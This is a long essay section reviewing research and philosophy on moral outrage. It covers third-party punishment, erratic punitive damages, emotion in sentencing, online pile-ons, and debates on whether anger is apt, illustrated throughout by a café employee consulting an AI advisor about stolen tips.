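The experiments support the claim about commitment better than the claim about speed. Fehr and Fischbacher asked third parties to set a penalty for every amount that A might give. Most chose to punish selfishness, although they did not yet know what A had done and so had no actual offence to react to. According to *Both Loved and Feared*, earlier research found that third-party punishment promotes cooperation even when it comes late or consists only of words.

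Hopfensitz and Reuben (2009) found that anger motivates people to punish offenders but also leads offenders to retaliate. Punishment worked well when offenders also felt guilt or shame, which made them less likely to retaliate and more likely to cooperate. A manager who is ashamed of taking an employee's tips may repay them after an angry confrontation, but one who only feels attacked may cut the employee's shifts.

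### Punishment as a signal of trustworthiness

Another answer to the second-order dilemma is that punishers do benefit in the long run, because other people trust them more. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) models this idea mathematically. A "Signaller" decides whether to punish someone's selfishness, and a "Chooser" then decides whether to take the Signaller as a partner. Some Signallers are trustworthy, meaning that they gain more by cooperating when trusted, while others gain more by exploiting their partners. The Chooser cannot see which type the Signaller is.

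In the model, trustworthy people usually lose less on balance by punishing. They have more to gain from deterring harm to others, for example because the victim may return the favour, and they tend to have more partners who can protect them from retaliation. Punishment is therefore evidence of trustworthiness, but how strong that evidence must be depends on what the Chooser could gain or lose. Suppose the Chooser's expected loss from exploitative partners is twice the expected gain from trustworthy ones, taking into account how common each type is. Accepting a punisher then benefits the Chooser only if trustworthy people are more than twice as likely as exploitative ones to lose little by punishing.

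Jordan and colleagues tested the model with a two-stage online experiment. First, a Signaller saw whether one person shared money with another, and could pay to punish selfishness. A Chooser then decided how much money to send to the Signaller. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the Signaller decided how much to return. Among 397 pairs, Choosers sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than non-punishers. Punishers were in fact more trustworthy, returning 8 percentage points more.

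In another condition, with 393 pairs, Signallers could also share money with someone themselves. The proportion who punished fell from 41% to 30%. Choosers now sent punishers only 4 points more than non-punishers, and punishers were no more generous in return. Helping remained a strong signal. Choosers sent helpers 37 points more than non-helpers, and helpers returned 22 points more. Observers therefore learn about a person's character from punishment mainly when they have little other information. For example, employees who have seen a customer tip well for years learn little more about the customer's character from seeing that customer shout at the manager.

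People also favoured helping in other experiments. Lotz and colleagues (2011) let third parties punish the person who had been unfair, compensate the victim, or do both. About 40% did both, 32% only compensated, and about 6% only punished. In *Why we don't always punish*, 82% of participants preferred to partner with third parties who compensated the victim. But third parties who punished were more popular than victims who punished, and participants were much less likely to favour someone who accepted an unfair offer on another person's behalf (45%) than someone who accepted one for themselves (73%). Doing nothing about a wrong to someone else can therefore make a person less trusted, even though punishing is not the best way to earn trust.

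Jordan and colleagues suggest that outrage may be what moves people to punish, so that punishers benefit from the signal without intending to send one, but they did not measure outrage. Kupfer and Tybur (2023) studied emotion directly in *Third-party punishers who express emotions are trusted more*. They reasoned that observers often fail to reward punishers because the motive for punishing is unclear, and that showing a moral emotion makes it clearer. Their three experiments, with 1,711 participants in total, supported this.

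*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* reports that observers place more trust in people who help without considering the cost to themselves, but not in people who punish that way. This is evidence against the idea that outrage is valuable because it stops people from weighing costs. Perhaps people who punish without stopping to think look impulsive rather than principled. Observers seem to want to know why someone is punishing, and visible anger can reveal the reason without showing that the person acted in haste.

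### Does voicing anger replace punishment?

Showing anger could lead to more punishment or take its place. Xiao and Houser tested this in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior* (2005) with 296 students who played the ultimatum game for $20. In 62 pairs, the responder could only accept or reject the proposed split. In the other 86, the responder could also write the proposer a message, delivered with the decision.

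Responders rejected 12 of the 20 offers of $4 or less (60%) when they could not write to the proposer, but only 6 of 19 (32%) when they could. Fifteen of those 19 responders wrote something that independent readers classified as negative. One accepted $4 while telling the proposer, "You suck, you are lucky I'm broke!" Xiao and Houser concluded that people use costly punishment partly to express how they feel, and use it less when they have a cheaper way to do so.

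The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. It comes from 39 decisions, and Xiao and Houser used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Proposers also weren't significantly more generous when they knew they might receive a message, so the experiment does not show that angry words deter unfairness as well as rejection does.

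It is also unclear why writing a message helped. Responders may have felt better after venting, or they may have seen the message itself as the punishment. The second explanation fits a finding in *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* (Molnar et al., 2020) that people were willing to choose a milder penalty if the offender would read the reason for it. If people want the wrongdoer to understand, it matters who hears the complaint. The café employee might accept a smaller penalty after telling the manager what the theft meant to them. Telling an AI might not have the same effect, although the AI could help them write to the manager.

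These experiments involved victims or players who could speak to an offender once. They do not show what happens when observers voice their anger to each other and earn trust by doing so, as they can on social media. *Morality in the anthropocene* argues that the impulse to punish becomes perverted there.

### Which functions need a feeling?

Outrage gets people to act against wrongdoing even when doing so leaves them worse off. Without outrage or some other strong motive, they would have good reason not to get involved. An institution could pay someone to punish instead, but in the experiments reported in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, cooperation fell when punishers made a profit, unless they were allowed to punish only unfair offers. This suggests that people need to be confident that punishment depends on wrongdoing. An unpaid punisher's anger can provide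 some of that confidence, but so can a well-designed rule.

Deterrence depends on what a potential wrongdoer expects to happen. If the café's owner checks the tip ledger every Friday and reliably acts on any shortfall, the manager has a reason to be honest even if the owner never gets angry. Anger is useful as a commitment to punish mainly where no such system exists. An owner can also calmly tell someone that they have broken a norm, as long as the message is clear and reaches them.

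Signalling is harder to separate from feeling. Punishing a wrongdoer can signal a person's character because it requires a sacrifice, which is smaller for trustworthy people. Visible anger adds information about the person's motive. An AI sacrifices nothing by calling the manager's conduct disgraceful, and a trustworthy system could produce those words no more easily than an untrustworthy one, but the employee may still trust the AI more for saying them.

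## Why does outrage lead to disproportionate punishment?

Anger may lead a customer to complain to the café's owner about the stolen tips, but it doesn't determine what penalty to ask for. A week's suspension, dismissal and a £5,000 fine might each feel right to someone who is angry enough. Most research on how people turn anger into a penalty concerns courts, where somebody has to set a sum of money or a number of days.

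### Level, slope and scatter

Punishment can be disproportionate in three ways. Penalties can be too harsh on average, they can differ too little between minor and grave wrongs, or they can vary too much between people punishing the same wrong.

Suppose a fair suspension for a café manager is 2 days for pocketing a few coins and 20 days for a year of theft. An owner who imposes 12 and 30 days gets the level wrong, since both suspensions are 10 days too long. An owner who imposes 10 and 12 days gets the average right but the slope wrong, because the suspension rises too little with the seriousness of the theft. The petty thief serves five times the fair suspension, and the serious one serves 8 days too few. If three owners respond to a year of theft with 2, 20 and 38 days, their average is right, but the manager's suspension depends on who owns the café.

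Telling all three owners to be more lenient would not make them agree, and a standard penalty could still be too harsh. The right remedy therefore depends on whether outrage makes punishments inconsistent or too severe.

### From outrage to dollars

American civil courts can order a wrongdoer to pay punitive damages, which are meant as punishment and are added to the victim's compensation. The amounts can seem arbitrary. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages* describes two identical cases against the carmaker BMW, argued in the same Alabama court before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

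Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, found that people largely agree on how outrageous an act is and how severely to punish it, but not on how large the penalty should be in dollars. They explain this with the outrage model, in which a wrong evokes outrage to a degree that depends on shared social norms. Outrage, together with the harm done, determines how severely a juror wants to punish. The juror then has to convert that wish into a sum of money, without any guidance from the case on how many dollars a given amount of outrage is worth.

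Jurors who assess punitive damages are doing what psychologists call "scaling without a modulus". A modulus is a reference point with a fixed value, such as a tone that listeners must rate as 10. Without one, listeners make up their own. One might rate a tone 10 and a louder tone 25, while another rates the same tones 200 and 500. They agree that the second tone is two and a half times as loud, but their numbers are far apart. Jurors' awards can differ in the same way, because the dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit.

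Leaving out the harm and the defendant's wealth, the model can be written as:

award = personal multiplier × f(outrage)

All jurors share the function f, which rises with outrage. The multiplier is each juror's own rate for converting outrage into dollars. Suppose three jurors agree on outrage ratings of 2, 4 and 6 for three cases, and f turns these ratings into 1, 5 and 20.

| Juror | Personal multiplier | Mild case (f = 1) | Serious case (f = 5) | Worst case (f = 20) |
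|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | $10,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Ben | $100,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Chloe | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $20,000,000 |

Each juror ranks the cases in the same order and awards 20 times as much in the worst case as in the mildest. But Chloe's award in the serious case is 100 times Amara's, and her award in the mild case is five times Amara's award in the worst one. Differences between jurors can therefore make awards across the whole system disproportionate to the severity of the wrongdoing, even when each juror's own awards rise with severity as they should.

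Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade tested the model in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997). They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and wrote ten cases in which a consumer sues a company over an injury. They varied the size of the company and, in four of the cases, the severity of the injury, which produced 28 versions. Each participant judged one version of every case and assumed that the victim had already received $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely to punish it, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group set punitive damages in dollars.

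The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 responses at random for each version and taking the median. They repeated this many times to see how well one set of juries predicted another. The correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for severity of punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars. With 30 people on each jury, the correlation for dollars rose to 0.80, because a larger group averages out more of the differences between its members' private scales.

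Average punishment ratings were almost perfectly correlated between men and women, across ethnic groups, and across income and education levels. Individuals may still have disagreed, because averaging hides differences within a group. The cases also ranged from nearly blameless companies to very reckless ones, which makes high correlations easier to get. But the people setting dollar amounts judged the same cases, so the range cannot explain why their agreement was so much weaker.

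Another result fits the idea of private multipliers more closely. Read the Sequences' *Unbounded Scales, Huge Jury Awards, and Futurism* reports that the case being judged accounted for 51% of the variation in how people ranked their awards, but only 6% of the variation in the dollar amounts. Like the three imaginary jurors, people agreed more on how to rank the cases than on how much money to award.

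If awards scatter because jurors have to convert their judgments into dollars, doing the conversion for them should reduce the scatter. Sunstein and colleagues tested this with simulated juries that rated only how severe the punishment should be. They converted the ratings into dollars using formulas estimated from all the participants' answers, one for medium-sized companies and one for large ones. They then compared the results with the median award that participants in the dollar group had set for each version. In 25 of the 28 versions, the converted ratings were closer to that median than the amounts juries chose themselves, and the typical error of the juries' own amounts was about twice as large.

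Legal scholars had found that real punitive awards are fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale. The model can explain this too, because taking logarithms turns each juror's multiplier into a constant added to every award and compresses the gaps between jurors. Sunstein and colleagues accept the finding but point out that defendants pay in dollars, where those gaps are not compressed.

The study covered only injuries to consumers, and people might agree less about outrage in cases of discrimination or sexual harassment. Participants also read short summaries, heard no lawyers and did not discuss the cases. Exxon funded the research while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, although the researchers say that the company bears no responsibility for their conclusions. The basic result doesn't depend on awards being too high, however, because private scales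 also make some awards too low.

A more severe injury did not make participants rate the company's behaviour as more outrageous, but it did make them want slightly more punishment, and average awards rose from $727,599 to $1,171,251. This matches Cushman's finding that outcomes affect punishment more than they affect judgments of wrongness. It seems to conflict with later evidence that outrage responds to the combination of bad intent and severe harm. The conflict may come from what participants were asked, since they rated how outrageous the behaviour was rather than how outraged they felt.

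### Judging one case, and judging together

Sunstein and colleagues found a smaller problem with how much ratings change with the seriousness of a case. When participants judged their first case without having seen any others, their ratings clustered towards the middle of the scale. When people could compare cases, they rated serious ones as more serious and mild ones as milder. Someone who hears only about the café manager's theft is therefore likely to judge it as closer to average than it is, whether it was a few coins or a year's tips.

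Comparing offenses helps only if people choose the right ones to compare. In *The outrage heuristic*, a review of this research, Sunstein (2024) argues that people judge how outrageous an act is relative to others in the same category. A customer judging a café manager's conduct, for example, may compare it with the worst thing a café manager could do, rather than with fraud or assault. Each penalty can then look reasonable within its category, even though the same people would reject the overall pattern if they saw it.

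Sunstein and colleagues tested whether discussion corrects individual quirks in judgments about punishment. About 3,000 people recorded a private judgment and then deliberated in groups of six until they agreed. On a scale from 0 to 8, discussion made the groups more extreme. Groups chose a stronger punishment than their median member had if that member favoured strong punishment, and a weaker one if that member favoured little. This widened the gap between lenient and severe punishments, which isn't necessarily an error.

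Deliberation mostly raised dollar awards. In a case about a man who nearly drowned on a defective yacht, the median individual award was $450,000 and the median jury award was $1 million. In 27% of cases, the group awarded at least as much as the highest amount any member had chosen alone. One group whose members had proposed between $200,000 and $10 million settled on $15 million. If the café staff decide together what the manager deserves, the penalty may therefore be harsher than most of them wanted beforehand.

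### Emotion in court

The outrage model explains how people put a number on outrage, but it doesn't show that a stronger feeling leads to a harsher penalty when the facts stay the same. Experiments with gruesome evidence come closer to testing this.

In an Australian experiment, 34.4% of mock jurors who read gruesome written evidence convicted the defendant, compared with 13.9% of those who didn't. But Wisconsin Law Journal's *The grim power of grim evidence* (2007) points out that the two groups read about different crimes. The killer tortured the victim in one version and stabbed her once in the other. The defendant was her husband, and jurors might reasonably think that torture points to an enraged husband more than to a stranger. *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (Bright and Goodman-Delahunty, 2006) varied written and photographic evidence separately and found that gruesome writing affected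 neither jurors' emotions nor their verdicts.

Gruesome photographs made jurors angrier at the defendant, but jurors who saw them convicted only slightly more often than jurors who saw neutral photographs (41.2% versus 38.2%). Both groups convicted more often than jurors who saw no photographs, so having pictures at all seems to have mattered much more than how gruesome they were. A 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues found more guilty verdicts with gruesome photographs than with neutral ones, but the effect was small. Anger may not be the cause, since disgust rather than anger explained the extra convictions in the experiments that CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* describes. Gruesome colour photographs also weakened the influence of strong defence evidence among people who are especially aware of their bodily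 sensations.

That last finding fits a broader view in *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like*, a 2025 paper on civil trials. American courts tend to worry that jurors will follow their feelings and ignore the evidence. Research suggests that emotion also affects verdicts indirectly, by changing how jurors interpret the evidence, much as anger led Ask and Pina's students to see more intent. Telling jurors to set their feelings aside may not undo this effect.

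These studies are about guilt, but Treadway and colleagues (2014) studied the severity of punishment in *Corticolimbic gating of emotion-driven punishment*. Thirty volunteers lay in a brain scanner and read about a man called John harming someone (AANS Neurosurgeon, 2014). The harm ranged from property damage to death and was clearly intentional in half of the stories. The wording was either graphic or plain. Graphic wording led to harsher punishment, specifically when John had acted intentionally.

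Graphic wording also increased activity in the amygdala, a brain area involved in emotion, and strengthened its communication with an area involved in decisions about punishment. When the harm was unintentional, a network that people use to work out what others are thinking became more active and appeared to suppress the amygdala's response. In Vanderbilt University's *Fault trumps gruesome evidence* (2014), the researcher René Marois calls this basically reassuring because it suggests that people don't let the horror of an accident determine how they treat whoever caused it. This may not be true of everyone, since *Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures during moral judgment in autism* reports that graphic wording increased punishment even for accidents.

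The result is less reassuring for people who did act intentionally, because their punishment depended partly on how vividly someone described the harm, which has no bearing on what they deserve. If the café employee writes that the manager "bled the staff dry", readers may want a harsher penalty than if the employee gave the amount.

*Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) studied real sentences, unlike experiments in which volunteers in a scanner know that nobody will go to prison. It examined 9,234 first-time juvenile offenders whom 209 judges in Louisiana sentenced during the football seasons from 1996 to 2012. Many people in the state are devoted to the Louisiana State University (LSU) football team, and the study used bookmakers' predictions to identify unexpected results. In the week after LSU lost a game it was expected to win, judges imposed sentences about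 32 days longer, or 6% of the average of 514 days.

Other findings suggest that the game was responsible. Judges with an undergraduate degree from LSU added 72 days, while other judges added 11, which was not statistically significant. Defeats in games expected to be close had no reliable effect, and neither did unexpected results of other prominent teams. But the sample contained only 14 upset losses, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Judges' choice between custody and probation did not change. Eren and Mocan also did not measure what the judges felt, which could have been anger, sadness or frustration.

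Black defendants received about 43 extra days after an upset, and white defendants about 5. The difference between the groups is significant only at the 10% level, which is fairly weak evidence. If the difference is real, a judge's bad mood lengthened sentences more for Black defendants than for white defendants.

This emotion had nothing to do with the defendants, so the study shows how incidental emotion carries over into sentencing, not how outrage at a crime affects it. Only 781 of the sentences followed an upset loss, so the effect lengthened the average sentence in the sample by less than three days. The inconsistency between cases is more troubling, because two teenagers who had done the same thing could receive sentences a month apart if only one of them came to court in the week after an upset loss.

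### Desert and deterrence

People who punish out of outrage usually think they are giving wrongdoers what they deserve. Whether their punishments are excessive depends partly on whether desert is the right standard. Another possible standard is deterrence, meaning how well a penalty will discourage future wrongs.

In a simple economic model, an offender who causes harm H and has a probability p of having to pay should pay H/p in total. If half of all offenders escape, those who are caught should pay twice the harm, so that the expected payment equals the harm. Compensation covers H, so punitive damages should be H/p − H, which equals H in this example. Sunstein sets the punitive part alone at twice the compensation in this example, but that would make the expected payment one and a half times the harm.

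Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade gave people cases that differed only in how likely the wrongdoer was to be caught, and this made no difference to the punitive damages they chose. In a second experiment, a strong majority rejected decisions to reduce penalties because detection was likely or to raise them because it was unlikely. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) found that participants expressed strong support for deterrence, but the sentences they chose depended on the seriousness of the offence and not on how likely offenders were to be caught.

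Sunstein concludes that a criminal justice system relying on ordinary people's intuitions will make serious and systematic errors. That follows if the purpose of punishment is to produce the best consequences. Someone who thinks wrongdoers should get what they deserve could reply that participants were right to ignore the chance of detection, since it doesn't make a theft any worse. On that view, outraged people are right to punish according to what the wrongdoer deserves, but they make errors because a feeling is a poor measure of it.

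### When many people punish at once

A jury decides on a single penalty, but nobody decides on the total if 5,000 people read about the tips online and each send the manager an angry message. Even if each message is a fair response to what the manager did, 5,000 of them, perhaps along with threats and the loss of a job, can add up to too severe a punishment. Punishment also becomes less consistent, because a manager who did the same thing but whose story did not spread would receive no messages.

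Sawaoka and Monin (2018) studied how observers view such pile-ons. They showed 3,377 participants racist, sexist or unpatriotic posts with angry replies, and asked for their impressions of one person who had replied. Participants viewed the same person more negatively when many others had also replied, because the number of replies made them feel more sympathy for the offender. They could evidently see that the total response was excessive, but they held it against individuals who had each written only one comment. Jordan and colleagues found that third parties who punish selfishness can earn trust, but joining a crowd may reduce it.

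The crowd may also grow because punishing is easier online. *Moral outrage in the digital age* argues that digital media expose people to more material that provokes outrage, reduce some of the drawbacks of expressing it, and increase many of the personal benefits. For example, a customer who posts a comment from home is less likely to face an unpleasant scene than one who confronts the manager, and may get hundreds of likes.

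Those likes can teach people to express more outrage. Brady and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and found that people who received more likes and shares than usual for outraged tweets were more likely to express outrage later. They found similar learning in experiments that controlled the feedback. This shows that rewards change how much outrage people express, but not necessarily how angry they are. The difference hardly matters to the target, since insincere messages also add to the total.

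A formal institution can keep punishment from accumulating this way by hearing a case once and imposing one penalty. People online could hold back when they see that thousands have already replied, but each has only a small effect on the total, and early commenters can't know how many will follow.

### Calm excess and angry correction

Institutions can also punish excessively without anyone being angry. By the economic formula, if only one tip thief in a hundred were caught, a manager who took £500 should pay £50,000, which most people would consider outrageous. The participants who refused to raise penalties when detection was unlikely were defending a limit on punishment that the formula doesn't include.

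Rules can create errors too. Eren and Mocan mention that Louisiana law requires secure custody until the age of 21 for certain grave juvenile crimes. A fourteen-year-old would therefore spend about seven years in custody and a seventeen-year-old about four for the same crime, whatever the judge's mood. The young people in their main sample who had disturbed the peace received an average of 313 days in custody or on probation. If that is too long for a first offence, football results can explain very little of the excess. These rules may reflect the anger of the people who first demanded them, but removing emotion from the courtroom would not correct them.

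Defenders of outrage can also argue that it corrects leniency towards the powerful. In the study by Sunstein and colleagues, participants found the behaviour of large companies no more outrageous than that of medium-sized ones, but made the large companies pay about twice as much on average ($1,009,994 versus $526,398). This makes sense if a penalty has to hurt, because a sum that would worry a smaller company may not worry a large one.

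The $4 million BMW case shows both sides of this argument. The company had sold a repainted car as new, and the buyer's compensation was $4,000. The highest civil penalty for comparable misconduct was around $2,000, a trivial amount for a carmaker. An angry jury could impose a penalty large enough to matter to the company, but $4 million was 1,000 times the buyer's loss. Alabama's highest court reduced the award to $2 million, and the US Supreme Court still found that amount grossly excessive.

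Reviews like this limit the harm that outraged juries can do. According to the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Checks and Balances on Punitive Damages*, punitive awards are rare, and in about half of cases judges reduce or reverse them or the parties settle for less. But Sunstein and colleagues note that courts seldom increase a punitive award that is too low, and that federal courts can't. A later court is therefore unlikely to correct a jury that was too lenient towards a powerful company.

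Outrage can correct leniency only if people notice the wrong. *A Modest Defence of Somewhat Selective Outrage* argues that, because people have limited resources for enforcing norms, it can be sensible to concentrate on well-established norms that everyone recognises, even when other wrongs are worse. That may help keep a norm alive, but it can also weaken the link between how serious a wrong is and how severely it is punished. Everyone understands that a manager who takes money from a tip jar is doing wrong, but few customers will ever be angry at a café chain that miscalculates holiday pay at all its branches, even though it may take far more from its staff.

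## Is anger ever the right response to wrongdoing?

Anger helps people enforce norms and makes them punish too harshly, but neither effect settles whether it is the right response to a wrong. Grief can make someone useless at work for months and still be the right response to a death. Defenders of anger often think it too can be right even when it does harm, while critics think angry people are making a mistake even when their anger does some good. Nearly all of these philosophers had humans in mind, usually victims. The AI that the café employee consults has lost no tips and may feel nothing, so only some of their arguments apply to it.

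### Is anger a mistake?

Aristotle thought that the right kind of anger was a virtue and, as Thomason notes in *The Moral Necessity of Anger*, that people seem foolish if they don't get angry when they should. The first-century Roman Stoic Seneca argued in *On Anger* that people should get rid of anger altogether. In his account, anger begins with an involuntary jolt, such as the employee might feel on seeing the ledger. The employee then accepts the thought that someone has wronged them and should be punished for it. Soon they want revenge whether or not it is justified, and reasoning no longer restrains them. Seneca compares this to jumping off a cliff, because people can choose not to jump but can't slow their fall once they have.

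One of Seneca's examples is Gnaeus Piso, a Roman governor who sentenced a soldier to death for returning from leave without his companion, because he assumed the soldier had murdered him. The companion turned up just before the execution, and the centurion in charge stopped it. Piso was furious. He had the soldier killed because the sentence still stood, the companion for causing that sentence, and the centurion for disobeying orders. Like the students who saw more intent in Jakob's behaviour when they were angry, Piso found reasons for what he already wanted to do.

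Seneca anticipated the objection that good people need anger to act. He answered that a good man will defend his father against attackers, and see a murderer punished, because it is his duty. The experiments on norm enforcement give some reason to doubt that duty alone would move enough people. Seneca's claim that nobody can moderate anger is also too strong, since anger only modestly changed the judgments of the students in Ask and Pina's study. But an AI advisor doesn't need anger to get involved, because someone has asked for its opinion. The main practical objection to Seneca's calm judge therefore doesn't apply to it.

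Martha Nussbaum, a contemporary philosopher influenced by the Stoics, argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) that anger includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer. If the employee thinks the manager's suffering will make up for the theft, they are mistaken, because it won't return the stolen tips. If the employee wants to lower the manager's status, the wish makes more sense, since humiliating someone can raise a victim's relative standing. But Nussbaum objects that this treats status as what matters about the theft. She makes an exception for what she calls Transition-Anger, the thought that something is outrageous and that somebody should do something about it. Roux (2025), in *Calm down, you'll make it worse*, describes this as closer to compassionate hope than to ordinary anger.

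Nussbaum's argument depends on whether ordinary anger includes a wish for payback. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) imagines being angry with a friend who has betrayed her. She might want the friend to recognise the pain the betrayal caused, which would hurt the friend, but she would not be satisfied if the friend broke a leg instead. Nussbaum could classify this as Transition-Anger, but then a lot of everyday anger would be acceptable. People can also want a wrongdoer to suffer simply because they think the wrongdoer deserves it. Nussbaum rejects that belief, but pointing out that punishment can't undo a theft is not enough to refute it.

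An AI advisor that nobody has wronged has no standing to win back, and if it feels nothing, it doesn't want payback either. But it can still recommend payback because it learned from the writing of people who wanted it, so Nussbaum's question is a good test of its advice. If the AI suggests that the owner warn every café in town about the manager, it should be able to explain what this would achieve besides making the manager miserable.

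### Indignation and responsibility

Strawson (1963) argued in *Freedom and Resentment* that anger is part of treating someone as a responsible person. If someone treads on your hand, it hurts as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but you resent the contempt far more. Resentment responds to the attitude that an action reveals, and rests on a demand that others show us some goodwill. Indignation is the same response on someone else's behalf, which makes it close to what psychologists call moral outrage. It rests on a demand that people show goodwill to everyone.

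Some excuses, such as "she didn't know", show that an injury involved no ill will, but leave the person as responsible as anyone else. Others, such as "he's only a child", lead people to drop the demand for goodwill and take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, seeing the person as someone to manage, treat or train. People can take this attitude towards a normal adult for a while, but it leaves no room for resentment, forgiveness or a real argument. A café owner who sees the manager only as a theft risk installs a camera, while an indignant owner demands an explanation, which treats the manager as someone who can give one and might be ashamed. Calm is therefore not always more respectful than anger. Strawson thinks that indignant people withdraw some of their goodwill from an offender because they still regard the offender as a member of the moral community.

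Strawson doesn't require much feeling on any particular occasion, since people can accept a punishment as just without "indignant boilings". But he holds that making the moral demand consists in being prone to attitudes such as indignation. A judge who is calm today still meets that condition if he is capable of indignation. On Strawson's account, a system that could never be indignant could report the demands that people make of the manager but couldn't make one itself.

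It is less clear whether this is a defect in an advisor. Strawson's main reason for keeping these attitudes is that humans couldn't give them up if they tried, so it is useless to ask whether they should. That reason doesn't apply to AI, because developers have some choice about which dispositions to train into a model. Strawson briefly considered what people should do if they could choose, and said they would have to weigh the gains and losses to human life. He added that it would not necessarily be rational to become more purely rational. His view therefore leaves the question about AI open, and the answer depends on how such advisors would affect people. One possible loss is that an advisor with a purely objective attitude might treat the employee's fury, too, as a problem to manage.

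### When anger fits the wrong

Srinivasan defends anger more directly, arguing that it can be apt, meaning that it fits the facts, even when it makes things worse. Emotion Researcher's *On the Ethics of Anger* illustrates the idea of fit with someone who resents a paperclip. The resentment can't be fitting, because paperclips can't wrong anyone. For Srinivasan, apt anger requires at least that the act was a moral violation, that the angry person knows about it and is angry because of it, and that the anger is proportionate. An employee who shouts at a manager because of a phone bill isn't aptly angry, even if the manager did steal the employee's tips. Someone who spends a lifetime furious at a friend for pretending to like a meal isn't aptly angry either, because the anger is disproportionate.

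Srinivasan begins with a 1965 debate between the novelist James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Buckley agreed that the treatment of Black Americans was terrible, but warned that their anger would bring them only despair and white violence. Srinivasan calls this the counterproductivity critique, and grants for the sake of argument that anger generally does make things worse. She replies that this is only one kind of reason not to be angry. If an unfaithful lover tells you not to be angry because it will only make them cheat more, the prediction may be correct, but it doesn't address whether you have reason to be angry. Victims of injustice often have to choose between responding to it fittingly and protecting themselves. Srinivasan considers this forced choice a further injustice, which she calls affective injustice.

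To explain what is valuable about anger that does no good, Srinivasan compares it with appreciating beauty. She imagines a person who has all the correct moral beliefs and does everything she ought to do, but feels nothing about injustice. Srinivasan doesn't think this person has done anything wrong, only that something is missing in her. Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, replies that an accurate appraisal of a wrong may be justified without giving anyone a reason to stay angry. On this view, the employee can recognise the theft as a serious betrayal and still let the anger go. Srinivasan would say that recognising an injustice is not the same as appreciating it. That may be true, but people can usually appreciate a painting at no risk to anyone, while anger can lead them to punish somebody unfairly. The comparison with beauty doesn't show that apt anger is worth having overall, and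 Srinivasan accepts that giving it up is sometimes a worthwhile sacrifice.

Myisha Cherry's *The Case for Rage* (2021) defends a kind of anger at racism that she calls Lordean rage, after the poet and activist Audre Lorde. Silva explains in *Review of Myisha Cherry's 'The Case for Rage'* that Cherry distinguishes kinds of anger by their target, their aim, the actions they lead to and the outlook behind them. "Wipe rage", for example, blames scapegoats and aims to get rid of them, as when unemployed white Americans blame Mexicans for taking their jobs. Lordean rage targets people who perpetuate racism or are complicit in it, and aims to change beliefs, policies and behaviour. In Ober's interview *Anger as an appropriate power source for social justice* (2021), Cherry adds that Lordean rage becomes inappropriate when it responds to an isolated incident. She can therefore accept much of the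 criticism of vengeful anger while denying that it applies to all anger.

Cherry and Srinivasan disagree about proportion. Cherry thinks the intensity of Lordean rage shouldn't count against it, because what looks like an overreaction to one insult may reflect many earlier ones. This is fair to the angry person, but it could be unfair to whoever delivered the latest insult if they are punished for all of them. An advisor can avoid this problem by accepting that the anger is reasonable while recommending a penalty that fits the single offence. Silva worries that if racism is pervasive, evidence of it is always available, so people who check whether their rage is justified may always conclude that it is.

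These defences are mostly about people who suffer injustice. Srinivasan largely sets aside uninvolved third parties, although she suspects that allowing people to be angry only about wrongs close to them would be parochial. Being uninvolved therefore doesn't rule out indignation. The greater difficulty for an AI is that apt anger is valuable as a way of appreciating a wrong, so angry words from a system that appreciates nothing would lack that value. Cherry warns white allies against exaggerating their anger for show and against assuming that they understand an experience because they share the anger. An AI that voices rage on a user's behalf without feeling anything is more open to both criticisms than an ally whose anger is real. Seneca was more permissive about pretence and thought an orator did better to imitate anger than to feel it. But an orator's audience expects a performance, while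 the employee has asked for honest advice.

A calm AI advisor that tells the employee only that anger won't help repeats the argument Srinivasan criticizes in Buckley. It could instead say, without needing to feel anything itself, that the employee has good reason to be furious and that shouting at the manager will probably lose them shifts.

### Can people have the insight without the excess?

Nussbaum, Srinivasan and Cherry all separate acceptable anger from the vengeful kind. The philosopher Agnes Callard doubts that this is possible. As Cameron and Spring summarise her view, the tendencies to hold grudges and to punish are part of anger as a moral response, and removing them may not even be desirable. She argues for grudges on the grounds that "once you have reason to be angry, you have reason to be angry forever", as quoted in a Metapsychology review. The employee is angry because the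 manager stole the tips, and the manager will still have stolen them even after repaying them and apologising.

In reply, Herman asks why a past wrong should stay so powerful, and compares it to rot in a window frame, which stops being upsetting once it is repaired. Callard could object that a window has no attitude towards its owner. Strawson's account offers a better answer. Someone who asks for forgiveness disowns the attitude their action showed, and the person who forgives accepts this. The theft still happened, but it no longer shows how the manager regards the staff.

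In *Anger Management*, Callard also argues that people who focus on how serious a wrong is become less sensitive to the wrongs they are about to commit in response. She describes being tempted to throw away a birthday present she was posting to a friend who had given her nothing. While she was angry, she saw nothing good in the friend's pleasure in the gift, so she couldn't weigh it against the satisfaction of spite. She concludes that no one person sees the whole of justice. In her view, a society needs both furious people and unusually calm ones, and we shouldn't think the calm ones would be better for getting a little angry.

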